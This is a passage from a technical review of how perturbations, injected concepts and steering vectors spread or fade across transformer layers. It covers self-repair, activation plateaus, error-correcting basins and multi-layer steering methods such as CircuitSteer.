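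Relative distance and cosine better indicate how strongly a deviation will affect later layers, because those layers respond mainly to an activation's direction. Absolute projection on a fixed direction is better for detecting whether later layers remove the deviation, because it can shrink only if they write against that direction.

### Tiny changes to an embedding

Jaca and colleagues moved the embedding of one token by about 0.0004 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer reasoning model. The absolute distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and fell in the last few layers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the exponent of 0.993 mentioned earlier means that doubling the initial change multiplied the distance by 1.99.

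Jaca and colleagues also measured how much attention and the MLP can stretch a perturbation at each layer. Both stretch their most sensitive directions at every layer, and the MLP does so more strongly towards the end of the network, where the overall distance falls. Normalisation explains part of this fall, but it can only weaken the layer's reaction, and the reaction must also oppose the deviation for the absolute distance to fall. They interpret the fall as the network settling on a next token, but they did not test this.

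The response is proportional only within a range of perturbation sizes. Jaca and colleagues found that below a certain size, the later distance stopped depending on the initial change and stayed at a floor set by rounding errors. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) divides the sizes into three ranges. The smallest changes vanish, rounding errors outweigh somewhat larger ones, and only changes above that range determine the result. A perturbation near the size of rounding errors either grows rapidly in the early layers or disappears completely.

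A perturbation can grow this rapidly and still be small compared with the activation. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a method for finding bugs in the training of large models, reports that rounding errors stayed small through 128 layers, relative to the values they affected.

Two perturbations of the same length can end up with very different lengths, depending on their directions. Fernando and Guitchounts computed an effective rank of about 7 for Llama's whole stack, compared with about 436 for its last layer alone. Training seems to produce this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the effective rank of the whole stack was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. Effective rank doesn't show that the remaining directions fail to survive, as Fernando and Guitchounts describe them, because it only compares directions with one another. A perturbation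 along one of them could keep its full length and still be tiny next to those the network amplifies.

### Injected concepts

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected something closer to a steering vector. They computed vectors for concepts such as "origami" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scaled each to length 1, multiplied it by a strength of up to 20 and added it to the activations at the tokens of a chosen sentence in one layer. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered activations returned towards 1, and the projection on the injected direction decayed exponentially.

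Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens perturbations. The falling cosine is poor evidence, since it would also fall if the residual stream grew. The decaying projection is better evidence, because it means later layers added something opposite to the injected direction. But they don't report the total length of the deviation, so part of it may have turned towards other directions. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports such a turn in a model trained to detect steering, where deviations caused by 18 concepts moved steadily towards one shared direction between layers 28 and 41.

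In another experiment, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence had received it. They converted the last token's activation at each layer directly into an answer. The answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. Information about the injection therefore built up at the last token over many of the same layers in which the injected component decayed.

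The model picked the right sentence out of ten up to 88% of the time when the injection was at layer 2, but did no better than chance when it was at layer 11 or later. Hahami and colleagues attribute this drop to the perturbation weakening and too few layers remaining. Part of the drop may simply come from setting the injection strength as an absolute length, which makes the same strength relatively weaker in later layers, where the residual stream vectors are longer.

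Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* by scaling each injection to the typical activation length at its layer. They used nine sentences and OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers. With injections four times the typical length, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the injection was at layer 0, but only 37.7% when it was at layer 6. Relative size therefore can't explain the whole effect of depth, at least in this model.

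Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the last token's activation at layer 24. For injections at layer 0, it was correct 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier was already correct 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were at chance, so a perturbation can leave a clear trace without affecting the answer. Before the model was trained at all, the classifier was correct 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing, so a trace that survives 24 layers doesn't show that the network learned to preserve it.

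### Altered text

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, perturbed the prompt itself with typos, scanning errors and other surface noise. They averaged the activations over all tokens and measured one minus the cosine between the clean and noisy averages. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, this difference was largest in the early layers, and between a fifth and three fifths of it had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it increased with depth, except when the noise replaced words with homophones, in which case 35–40% of it disappeared.

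This measure falls as the norm of the residual stream grows, so an increase is good evidence that the perturbation itself grew. The result for Llama-3-8B is the opposite of what Hahami and colleagues found in its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, where the cosine returned towards 1. The two groups averaged over different tokens and prompts, but the kind of perturbation probably explains more of the disagreement. Misspelt text gives the model different tokens to process from the first layer on, whereas an injected vector has no basis in the text.

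In the Qwen2.5 family, the build-up was stronger in larger models. The average difference in the last third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the first third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 times at 7 billion and 4.10 times at 14 billion.

Labiosa and colleagues then tested at which layers undoing the change would help. They took questions that a model answered correctly from clean text but not from noisy text, replaced one layer's activation with that from the clean run, and counted the repaired answers. The replacement worked best at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B and at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5. Across layers in these two models, the size of the difference and the rate of repair correlated at between −0.72 and −0.88, so the layers that the noise moved most were generally not those where restoring the activation helped.

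In Llama this makes sense, because the difference builds up towards the output and restoring an early layer gives all the later layers clean input. It is harder to explain in Phi-3.5, where the difference is also largest early on, unless most of the drop comes immediately after the embedding. The evidence is weak. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent points, and the restoration tests used only 50 question pairs in Phi-3.5 and 100 in Llama. In Gemma-2-9B the correlation was positive, at 0.39, but Labiosa and colleagues discount that result because even restoring every layer repaired only 60% of the model's answers.

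A large deviation at some layer is therefore a poor reason to steer there, and the effect on the output must be measured separately.

### Flipped bits

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured a perturbation's effect only on the model's output. They simulated hardware faults by flipping one bit in one activation value while the model computed the first token of its answer. They tested each layer of Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B on two sets of questions with fixed answer choices, ARC and BoolQ. Accuracy was about the same whichever layer had the fault, except in the last three or four layers, where faults lowered it more.

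Later layers only partly masked the faults. Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% on ARC without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 layers, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. An early or middle fault lowered the score by three to four points, and a late one by about five.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction in the layers after the fault. Measuring accuracy cannot confirm this, because the right answer can still score highest when the deviation persists to the output. The last layers may also be unusual. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) shows that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half, except the last few, change the residual stream much less relative to its norm than earlier layers do. If the smaller models share this pattern, a fault near the output would corrupt a more important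 contribution.

Within the last layer, faults did the most harm in the MLP's final step, where they cut Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0% to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the step compressing a long vector into a shorter one. The same step also writes the MLP's result into the residual stream, where steering vectors are added.

### Predicting each layer's gain

A layer's gain is how much the output moves per unit of steering applied at that layer. Plotting the gain of every layer gives a gain profile. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, predicted these profiles with a small linear model and then checked the predictions against the full network.

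They used three sizes of GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, and ten classification tasks covering matters such as toxicity and sentiment. For each task and layer, they took the difference in means at the last token and scaled it to length 1, which gives a direction v_k. The steering vector is then u_k = c_k v_k, where the coefficient c_k sets its strength. They add it just before layer k, so for small deviations the last token's deviation follows

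e_{k+1} ≈ A_k (e_k + c_k v_k)

This is the earlier error recursion without w_k, except that the push enters before the layer instead of after it.

In GPT-2-large, e_k has 1,280 entries. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe it with 32 numbers, its components along 32 directions chosen for each layer. One of these directions is v_k. To find the other 31, they send pushes along the concept directions through the average Jacobians of successive layers and keep directions that the pushes reach. Let P_k be the matrix whose columns are the 32 directions at layer k, and let P_kᵀ be its transpose, which converts a full vector into its 32 components. The small model then needs two things at each layer:

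Ā_k = P_{k+1}ᵀ A_k P_k  and  b_k = P_{k+1}ᵀ A_k v_k

The 32-by-32 matrix Ā_k replaces the layer's Jacobian, and b_k describes a unit push just after it has passed through layer k. For a model with N layers, the predicted gain is

g_k = q Ā_{N−1} ⋯ Ā_{k+1} b_k

where q picks out the component along the concept's direction at the output. The formula follows the push through all the later layers and reads off how much of it ends up along the concept. Nettasinghe and Joseph compute this for each prompt separately and then average the gains.

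The real gain was measured in two runs on a separate set of prompts, one with 0.1 v_k added before layer k and one with it subtracted. The gain is the difference between the two average final scores, divided by 0.2. The table gives the average agreement between the predicted and measured profiles. Spearman correlation depends only on how the layers rank, while Pearson correlation also depends on the shape of the two curves.

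| Model | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Thirty-two directions out of 1,280 can give such good predictions because the pushes stay mostly within a few directions, which fits the narrowing that Fernando and Guitchounts measured. When Nettasinghe and Joseph filled up the 32 with random directions instead, the predictions got worse.

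The gain profiles differed between tasks. In some, the gain rose almost steadily towards the last layers, which matches the one-number model with a factor below 1, where early pushes fade. In others, the gain was similar across a broad stretch of middle and late layers, or peaked before the end. No single layer is therefore best for every concept, even within one language model.

Nettasinghe and Joseph interpret these figures as a general trend for larger models to be easier to approximate with a small linear one. Three models from one family are weak evidence for this. Nearly all the improvement came between GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, and some tasks were already easy to predict in the smaller models. The correlations also don't measure errors in scale. Both would still be perfect if every predicted gain were twice the true one.

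### The minimum-energy schedule

Once the gains are known, they determine how to divide a push among the layers. In the linear approximation, the final score moves by the sum of g_k c_k. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of a schedule as the sum of the squared coefficients, c_k². To move the score by Δ with the least energy, the coefficients should be

c_k = Δ g_k / (g_0² + g_1² + … + g_{N−1}²)

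so each layer receives a push in proportion to its gain. Squaring penalises large coefficients, which is why a layer with a low gain still gets a small share.

For example, suppose four layers have gains of 0, 0, 3 and 1, and the target is a shift of 2.

| Schedule | Coefficients | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum energy | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Last layer only | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4 |

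Nettasinghe and Joseph applied each schedule to the full GPT-2-large network and increased the schedule's overall strength until the score reached the target. The schedule computed from the gains needed the least energy, or tied for the least, in every task. Uniform injection was usually the next best and often needed two to five times as much. Steering only the last layer frequently needed about ten times as much, and steering some other single layers needed hundreds of times as much or more.

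The factor for uniform injection depends only on how uneven the gains are. In the linear approximation, it equals 1 + (σ/μ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the gains and μ is their mean. A factor of two to five therefore implies that the gains vary widely across layers, with a standard deviation one to two times their mean.

These ratios make the savings look larger than they are. Energy is a sum of squares, so five times the energy corresponds to coefficients only about 2.2 times as large. This definition of energy also favours spreading a push over many layers. If all 36 layers of GPT-2-large had the same gain, dividing a push equally among them would cut its energy to a thirty-sixth, though the lengths of the smaller pushes would add up to the same total. Since the residual stream grows with depth, measuring each push relative to the size of the stream at its layer would shift the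 best schedule towards later layers.

Low energy also doesn't guarantee good text. The score is a projection of the final activation, and Nettasinghe and Joseph did not test whether steering made the models' output less toxic or more fluent.

The 32-dimensional model covers only pushes on the last token. Such a push cannot affect earlier tokens, so holding them fixed introduces no error in this test. Many steering methods also push earlier tokens, and those deviations reach the last token through attention, a route the model leaves out.

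The pushes were also small. The main comparison used a length of 0.1, further tests went up to 0.5, and the target shifts were at most 0.2. Agreement stayed high over much of that range, but ordinary steering can push activations far enough for the Jacobians to change. The test also compared averages over many prompts, so an individual prompt could have a gain profile quite different from the one the model predicts.

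## Evidence that later layers undo earlier changes

A perturbation can fade because later layers cancel it or because the rest of the residual stream grows, making the perturbation relatively smaller. Experimenters can test for cancellation directly by removing, rescaling or rotating part of an activation and measuring which of these changes later layers counteract, and how strongly. Most of these experiments do not use steering vectors, so whether their results apply to steering has to be argued separately.

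The earliest evidence comes from ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something unrelated to the prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by substituting outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer then raised the score of the expected next token by more than usual, and late MLPs that normally lower this score lowered it less. For middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. This self-repair was usually incomplete,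 varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales whatever remains in the residual stream, so some self-repair may be a by-product of this rescaling.

A second group of studies perturbed activations without removing any component. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. A 40-degree rotation is a large change, since a push at right angles to the activation would have to be 84% as long as the activation to turn it that far. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed as soon as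 the rotation began. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that such regions have sharp boundaries and become better defined with training and model size, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

Self-repair and plateaus appear when an experimenter intervenes on the model, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked for correction in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they computed the cosine between what each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. The mean for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous one added. Layers further apart had cosines near zero or positive. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3,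 OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two thirds of the layers, and was absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

A cosine of −0.2 is too far from zero to be due to chance. Unrelated random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have cosines within about 0.016 of zero, and the cosines between neighbouring layers' contributions to different tokens stay within about 0.033. The average correction is modest, though. If two neighbouring contributions have the same length, the second removes a fifth of the first.

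Models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear after 21%, and kept strengthening. The amount of correction also depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had on average 12.4 neighbouring pairs with a cosine below −0.1, and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, were among the most corrected tokens. Patrawala and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context. For the digits "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might include hundreds, thousands and millions.

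A negative cosine could arise because the second layer responds to the first or because both respond to something earlier. To test whether the second responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 and passed the result to the next layer. The cosine fell almost linearly as the factor increased, so the next layer opposed larger contributions more strongly. When the factor was 0, the cosine sometimes turned positive, especially in early layers, which means that the next layer added some of the missing contribution itself, a behavior that resembles self-repair.

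The correction began to weaken at larger factors. According to the paper's discussion, this happens when the contribution is more than doubled, but the range in its appendix corresponds to more than tripling it. Some limit is unavoidable because normalisation bounds how much a layer can write, and a large enough push will always exceed that bound.

### What the eigenvalues do to a push

Patrawala and colleagues next asked whether the second layer shrinks all of the first layer's contribution or only parts of it. They used the earlier matrix D_k, which gives a layer's response to a small change in its input. Averaging D_k with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors. If a change of size 1 lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the layer adds λ in the same direction, making the total 1 + λ.

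| Eigenvalue | The layer's response to a push of 1 | What remains along the push |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

They examined 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other, and in each case took the 50 eigenvectors along which the first layer's contribution was largest. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, meaning that the second layer almost entirely cancelled the first layer's contribution along some directions and strengthened it by about half along others. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered near 0.

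A push that combines the two kinds of direction can lose one of its two components without getting shorter. Suppose a push has a component of 1 along a direction with eigenvalue −1 and a component of 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5. The layer cancels the first component and increases the second to 1.5, so the push's length grows from 1.41 to 1.5. The selected eigenvectors also account for little more than 15% of the contribution's squared length, so these clusters do not describe how the layer treats the rest.

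A push can persist even when an eigenvalue is −1, because averaging the matrix with its transpose discards the part of the layer's reaction at right angles to the push. Suppose a layer responds to a push of (1, 0) by adding (−1, 2), and to (0, 1) by adding (−2, −1). Both eigenvalues of the averaged matrix are −1, but the push (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), which has no component in the original direction and is twice as long. Similarly, the exponential decay that Hahami and colleagues found along an injected direction does not show whether the whole deviation shrank.

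### Plateaus and the proportional response

GPT-2 has plateaus but lacks the opposition between neighbouring layers, so plateaus must have another cause, at least in that model. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied them in GPT-2 Large using pairs of texts that differed only in the last token. They moved that token's early-layer activation in small steps from its value in one text to its value in the other, and recorded which text's output the result resembled. For some pairs, the output hardly changed at first, switched quickly somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. For others, it changed steadily throughout, with no plateau.

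Each additional layer between the change and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. Holding the MLPs' outputs fixed removed the plateaus, but holding attention's outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without normalisation.

These flat regions can be consistent with Jaca and colleagues' finding that doubling a tiny change to an embedding doubled its effect in the middle layers. A plateau only needs a low slope, and a response with a low slope can still be proportional. For example, if a late activation moves by 0.1 for each degree that an early one rotates, up to 40 degrees, and by 2 for each of the next ten degrees, the first 40 degrees look flat by comparison, but doubling the rotation from 10 to 20 degrees still doubles the movement from 1 to 2.

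| Rotation | Movement of the late activation |
|---|---|
| 0.01° | 0.001 |
| 0.02° | 0.002 |
| 20° | 2 |
| 40° | 4 |
| 50° | 24 |

The response is exactly proportional up to 40 degrees, but this part looks flat on a graph that extends to 24. Consistent with this, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the Jacobians of the MLPs were small on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary between them.

The choice of measure exaggerates the flatness in some experiments. Heimersheim and Mendel mainly used KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its curve starts out flat even if the activations respond in exact proportion. But this cannot explain the whole plateau, because KL divergence rose immediately when they perturbed random vectors, and distances between late activations also show plateaus.

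A gain measured with small pushes therefore applies only inside a plateau. In the example, it predicts that a 50-degree rotation moves the late activation by 5, but the actual movement is 24. Two 25-degree pushes in the same direction would each move it by 2.5 if applied alone, but together they would move it by 24. The linear formulas that Nettasinghe and Joseph used to divide a small push among layers would not account for this interaction.

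### Mixtures of concepts break plateaus later

If later layers suppressed every change equally, they would also suppress the changes that carry a model's computation, so theorists expect the suppression to be more selective. A model probably represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, and each active concept adds small components along many other concepts' directions. A useful correction would remove these small components while preserving a real change in one concept.

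Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, kept its length constant, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that makes this movement exceed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum movement along the less responsive direction, then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two.

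Let x be the amount of the first direction in a mixture, as a fraction of the amount that breaks the plateau on its own, and let y be the same for the second. (The amounts are sines of angles.) They then found the exponent p for which the mixtures that just break the plateau best satisfy

x^p + y^p = 1

When a push is split evenly between two equally sensitive directions, p determines how much longer it must be than a push along only one of them.

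| Exponent p | x and y at the boundary | Total push, relative to one direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Very large | 1 | 1.41 |

When p = 2, a push along a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau as easily as a push along either one, so the two directions have no special status. When p is above 2, the model responds more readily to a push along one direction than to a push of the same length split between both.

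In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for difference-in-means directions representing concepts such as gender, sentiment and particular languages. Two automated methods of finding directions that a model might use gave medians of about 2.2. Random directions gave about 2.0, and so did differences between randomly paired activations, which share the statistics of the concept directions but not their meaning. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the concept directions into random ones, p fell from 2.4 to 2.0. The p for concept directions stayed above 2 in five other models and when they changed the layers, threshold or kind of text.

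The control with randomly paired activations addresses a weakness in earlier work. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that pushing an activation towards another real activation moves it off a plateau sooner than a random push does. Lee (2024) explained that the random pushes were a poor comparison, because their directions came from subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the original result.

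An extra 5% is small, but it applies to a mixture of only two directions, and noise usually involves many. If the same formula held for 100 equally sensitive directions, an evenly spread push would have to be 35% longer than one along a single direction, though this is an extrapolation because the experiments covered only pairs. The measured exponent may also be too low, because differences in means are probably imperfect estimates of the directions a model uses. In a small artificial network whose true feature directions are known, p was between 3 and 3.4 along those directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions about 37 degrees away from them.

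The exponent p does not measure overall resistance to a concept, because the formula measures each direction against its own threshold. Two concepts could have the same p and very different plateau-breaking angles. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness to disturbance, or a tendency to return activations to the region that normal text occupies, without any mechanism that treats fixed concept directions separately.

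### Attracting basins

The idea that activations return to normal regions is central to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026). In their method, called a spherical probe, they take an activation, choose a direction at right angles to it, and rotate the activation towards that direction through a full circle around the origin, keeping its length constant. They pass the points on this circle through several layers and measure the speed at each point, which is how far the output moves for a small change in angle. A stretch of low speed is a basin, because the layers bring activations there closer together than activations elsewhere on the circle. A peak in speed between two basins is a barrier.

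In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, activations from real text lay in basins, and a barrier usually separated two activations taken from different places in the text. Synthetic activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, mostly shared a single basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarly, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that activations assembled from learned features lack the plateaus of real ones.

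Basins in this sense need not contract, because the output moves slowly there only relative to the rest of the circle. If a small rotation that moves the input by 1 moves the output by 2 inside a basin and by 6 at the barrier, nearby activations still spread apart inside the basin, but more slowly than at the barrier. The stability guarantees for contracting layers would then not apply.

Evidence that basins attract activations comes from following synthetic activations through the network. Real activations generally get longer from layer to layer, but the synthetic ones got shorter at many layers. After more layers, they began to grow at close to the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a drift towards natural regions. The shortening is good evidence of correction, because a layer can shorten an activation only by adding a vector that points partly in the opposite direction.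 The later return to normal growth is weaker evidence, because each layer also adds its own contribution, and the sum could come to look natural while still containing much of the synthetic vector.

This account treats steering as a move from one basin to another. A weak push has little effect because the activation stays in its original basin. Once the activation is in the new basin, pushing harder also has little effect until the activation leaves on the other side. The effect of steering would therefore level off at both low and high strengths even if no layer cancelled any of the push.

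### Adaptive strength in a language-switching trial

Finlayson and colleagues tested this account by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, where success is easy to judge from the script of the next token. They computed a direction by subtracting the average layer 16 activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia. Along this direction, the spherical probe showed two basins, the first containing points that led to English tokens and the second containing points that led to Chinese tokens.

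Their adaptive method chooses the steering strength separately for each activation. It locates the activation's current basin and looks for other speed minima along the steering direction. It then sets the strength, up to a maximum, so that the activation lands on the deepest of these minima. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, which often means that the output is already Chinese, the method adds nothing. If there is no other minimum, as happened in under 0.5% of cases, it uses a fixed strength. By the earlier test this is closed-loop steering, because the push depends on the activation, although the method acts at only one layer.

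The main baseline was a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The table gives the script of the most probable next token for 10,000 other tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web pages not used in the tuning. The remaining predictions, such as punctuation, belong to neither script.

| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb |
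|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The last row uses the best strength for each token, found by trying several, so it is a limit and not a usable method. Adaptive steering did better than the tuned fixed strength on both sets of text, but tuning the strength improved results much more than adapting it did. Finlayson and colleagues report a 19% relative reduction in non-Chinese tokens on FineWeb. The absolute reduction was 1.6 percentage points on FineWeb and 0.6 on Wikipedia.

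The adaptive method closed 37% of the remaining gap to the best possible result for non-Chinese tokens on FineWeb, and 9% on Wikipedia. One would expect feedback to have a larger advantage on unfamiliar text, because a fixed setting suits the conditions it was tuned for.

The trial is stronger evidence for adapting the steering strength than for the theory of basins, because the only practical alternatives it tested were fixed strengths. A simpler closed-loop rule that brings every activation to the same feature strength might work equally well without locating any basins, and would not need to pass many trial points through several layers for each token. The trial also scored only the next token's script, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese text was fluent or made sense.

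### Opposition to steering vectors

Self-repair is most relevant to steering that removes information. After an ablation, the prompt still contains whatever led the model to compute the missing information, so a later component can compute it again. Steering by directional ablation could trigger the same recomputation. This mechanism would not lead later layers to undo a steering vector that adds something the model would not have computed from the prompt.

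One of Rushing and Nanda's experiments is closer to adding a vector. They took an attention head's output, added it to the residual stream that the same head reads, and ran the head again. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to how much of their output was added. Others contributed more, and some did both. Meaningful content added to the residual stream can therefore be opposed or reinforced, depending on which component reads it.

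The part of self-repair that comes from normalisation should matter little for steering, because the model's choice of token depends on the differences between scores. Suppose one token has a score of 10 and its closest rival has 9. A push adds 0.5 to the first score and makes the final activation 2% longer. Normalisation divides both scores by 1.02, which leaves 10.29 and 8.82. The first score loses about two fifths of what the push added, but its lead over the rival is 1.47, almost the full 1.5 it would have been without rescaling.

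Correction between neighbouring layers is a more plausible obstacle to steering. It cancels directions that the previous layer has just written, so they are unlikely to be mere noise. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need large pushes because it has to exceed this correction, and they cite work that amplified a feature to ten times its normal maximum. They did not test the idea by steering a model, and plateaus could explain the large pushes equally well. A steering vector computed as a difference in means also contains everything that has accumulated in the residual stream up to its layer, including content that earlier corrections left in place, so only its most recently written part would resemble what the next layer usually cancels.

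The plateau experiments suggest that concept vectors get through more easily than noise of the same size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give an example from Gemma-2-9B in which they rotated activations at layer 2 by 30 degrees towards poverty. The model continued a neutral sentence about meeting someone with a story about a man too poor to buy food, so the later layers had not undone the change. In the language trial, even the untuned vector made most of the next tokens Chinese after half the network had processed it. Neither result rules out partial cancellation, which could have weakened both effects without reversing them. (A steered model can also return to its usual behaviour partway through an answer, but that recovery happens across tokens and needn't involve any cancellation between layers.)

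Later layers are more likely to undo small pushes. A concept vector that stays within the plateau has little effect, even if it would reach the boundary slightly sooner than a random vector. Splitting a strong push into many weak ones could therefore fail if the layers in between pull the activation back before the next push, or work well if the pushes add up and cross the boundary. One could use the Jacobians to find out which happens. Patrawala and colleagues propose steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel. Comparing such pushes with equally long ones along directions whose eigenvalues are near −1 would show how much of a steering vector's effect this cancellation removes.

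## Steering several layers compared with steering one

Trials of multi-layer steering score the model's text, so they can show whether extra layers are worth steering. They are weaker evidence about why, because adding layers usually adds strength. An experimenter who adds a vector of length 1 at one layer and then at four has quadrupled the total push. To find out what the number of layers does by itself, each push would have to shrink to a quarter. None of the trials in this section does this. (The minimum-energy schedules did compare ways of dividing a push that reached the same score, but that score came from activations, not text.)

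### CircuitSteer

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) steers several layers, on the premise that pushes at different layers interfere with one another unless their directions agree. The method relies on sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that describe an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. The paper used published autoencoders for layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B and for five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

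For each pair of successive layers in the set, CircuitSteer links a feature in the lower layer to one in the upper layer if both are active on the same text and the cosine between their directions is above 0.10. It scores each link by how much more often the link occurs in texts with the unwanted property than in texts without it. For example, a link that occurs in 40% of toxic texts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.3. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring links and averages the directions of the linked features at each layer. It multiplies every average by the same coefficient, which is negative for suppression, and adds the result to the activation at that layer. All the vectors come from unsteered runs, so this is independent estimation.

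The alignment requirement is mild. Two unit pushes with a cosine of 0.10 between them are 84 degrees apart, and their sum has length 1.48, compared with 1.41 for pushes at right angles.

The main trial covered four tasks in each model: two sets of toxic prompts (RealToxicityPrompts and Jigsaw), anger, and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a view the user has stated. For each method, Saadatinia and colleagues chose the setting that most reduced the unwanted behaviour, scored from 0 to 1, while keeping perplexity below 1.5 times that of the unsteered model. Only CircuitSteer reduced the score by at least 0.02 in all eight cases.

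However, at least one rival beat CircuitSteer in five of the eight cases. Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of 20 attention heads, reduced anger in Gemma by 0.230, compared with 0.135 for CircuitSteer, and sycophancy in Llama by 0.356, compared with 0.156. A written instruction also beat CircuitSteer on sycophancy in Llama, with a reduction of 0.202. Representation Engineering, another steering method, reduced anger in Llama by 0.147, compared with CircuitSteer's 0.091. On Jigsaw in Llama, four rivals did better than CircuitSteer, whose reduction of 0.034 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On RealToxicityPrompts in Gemma, the best rival's reduction was 0.119 and CircuitSteer's was 0.113, a difference too small to matter. Inference-Time Intervention failed to qualify in three cases, so the argument for CircuitSteer is that it seldom fails.

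### Ordinary vectors at the same layers

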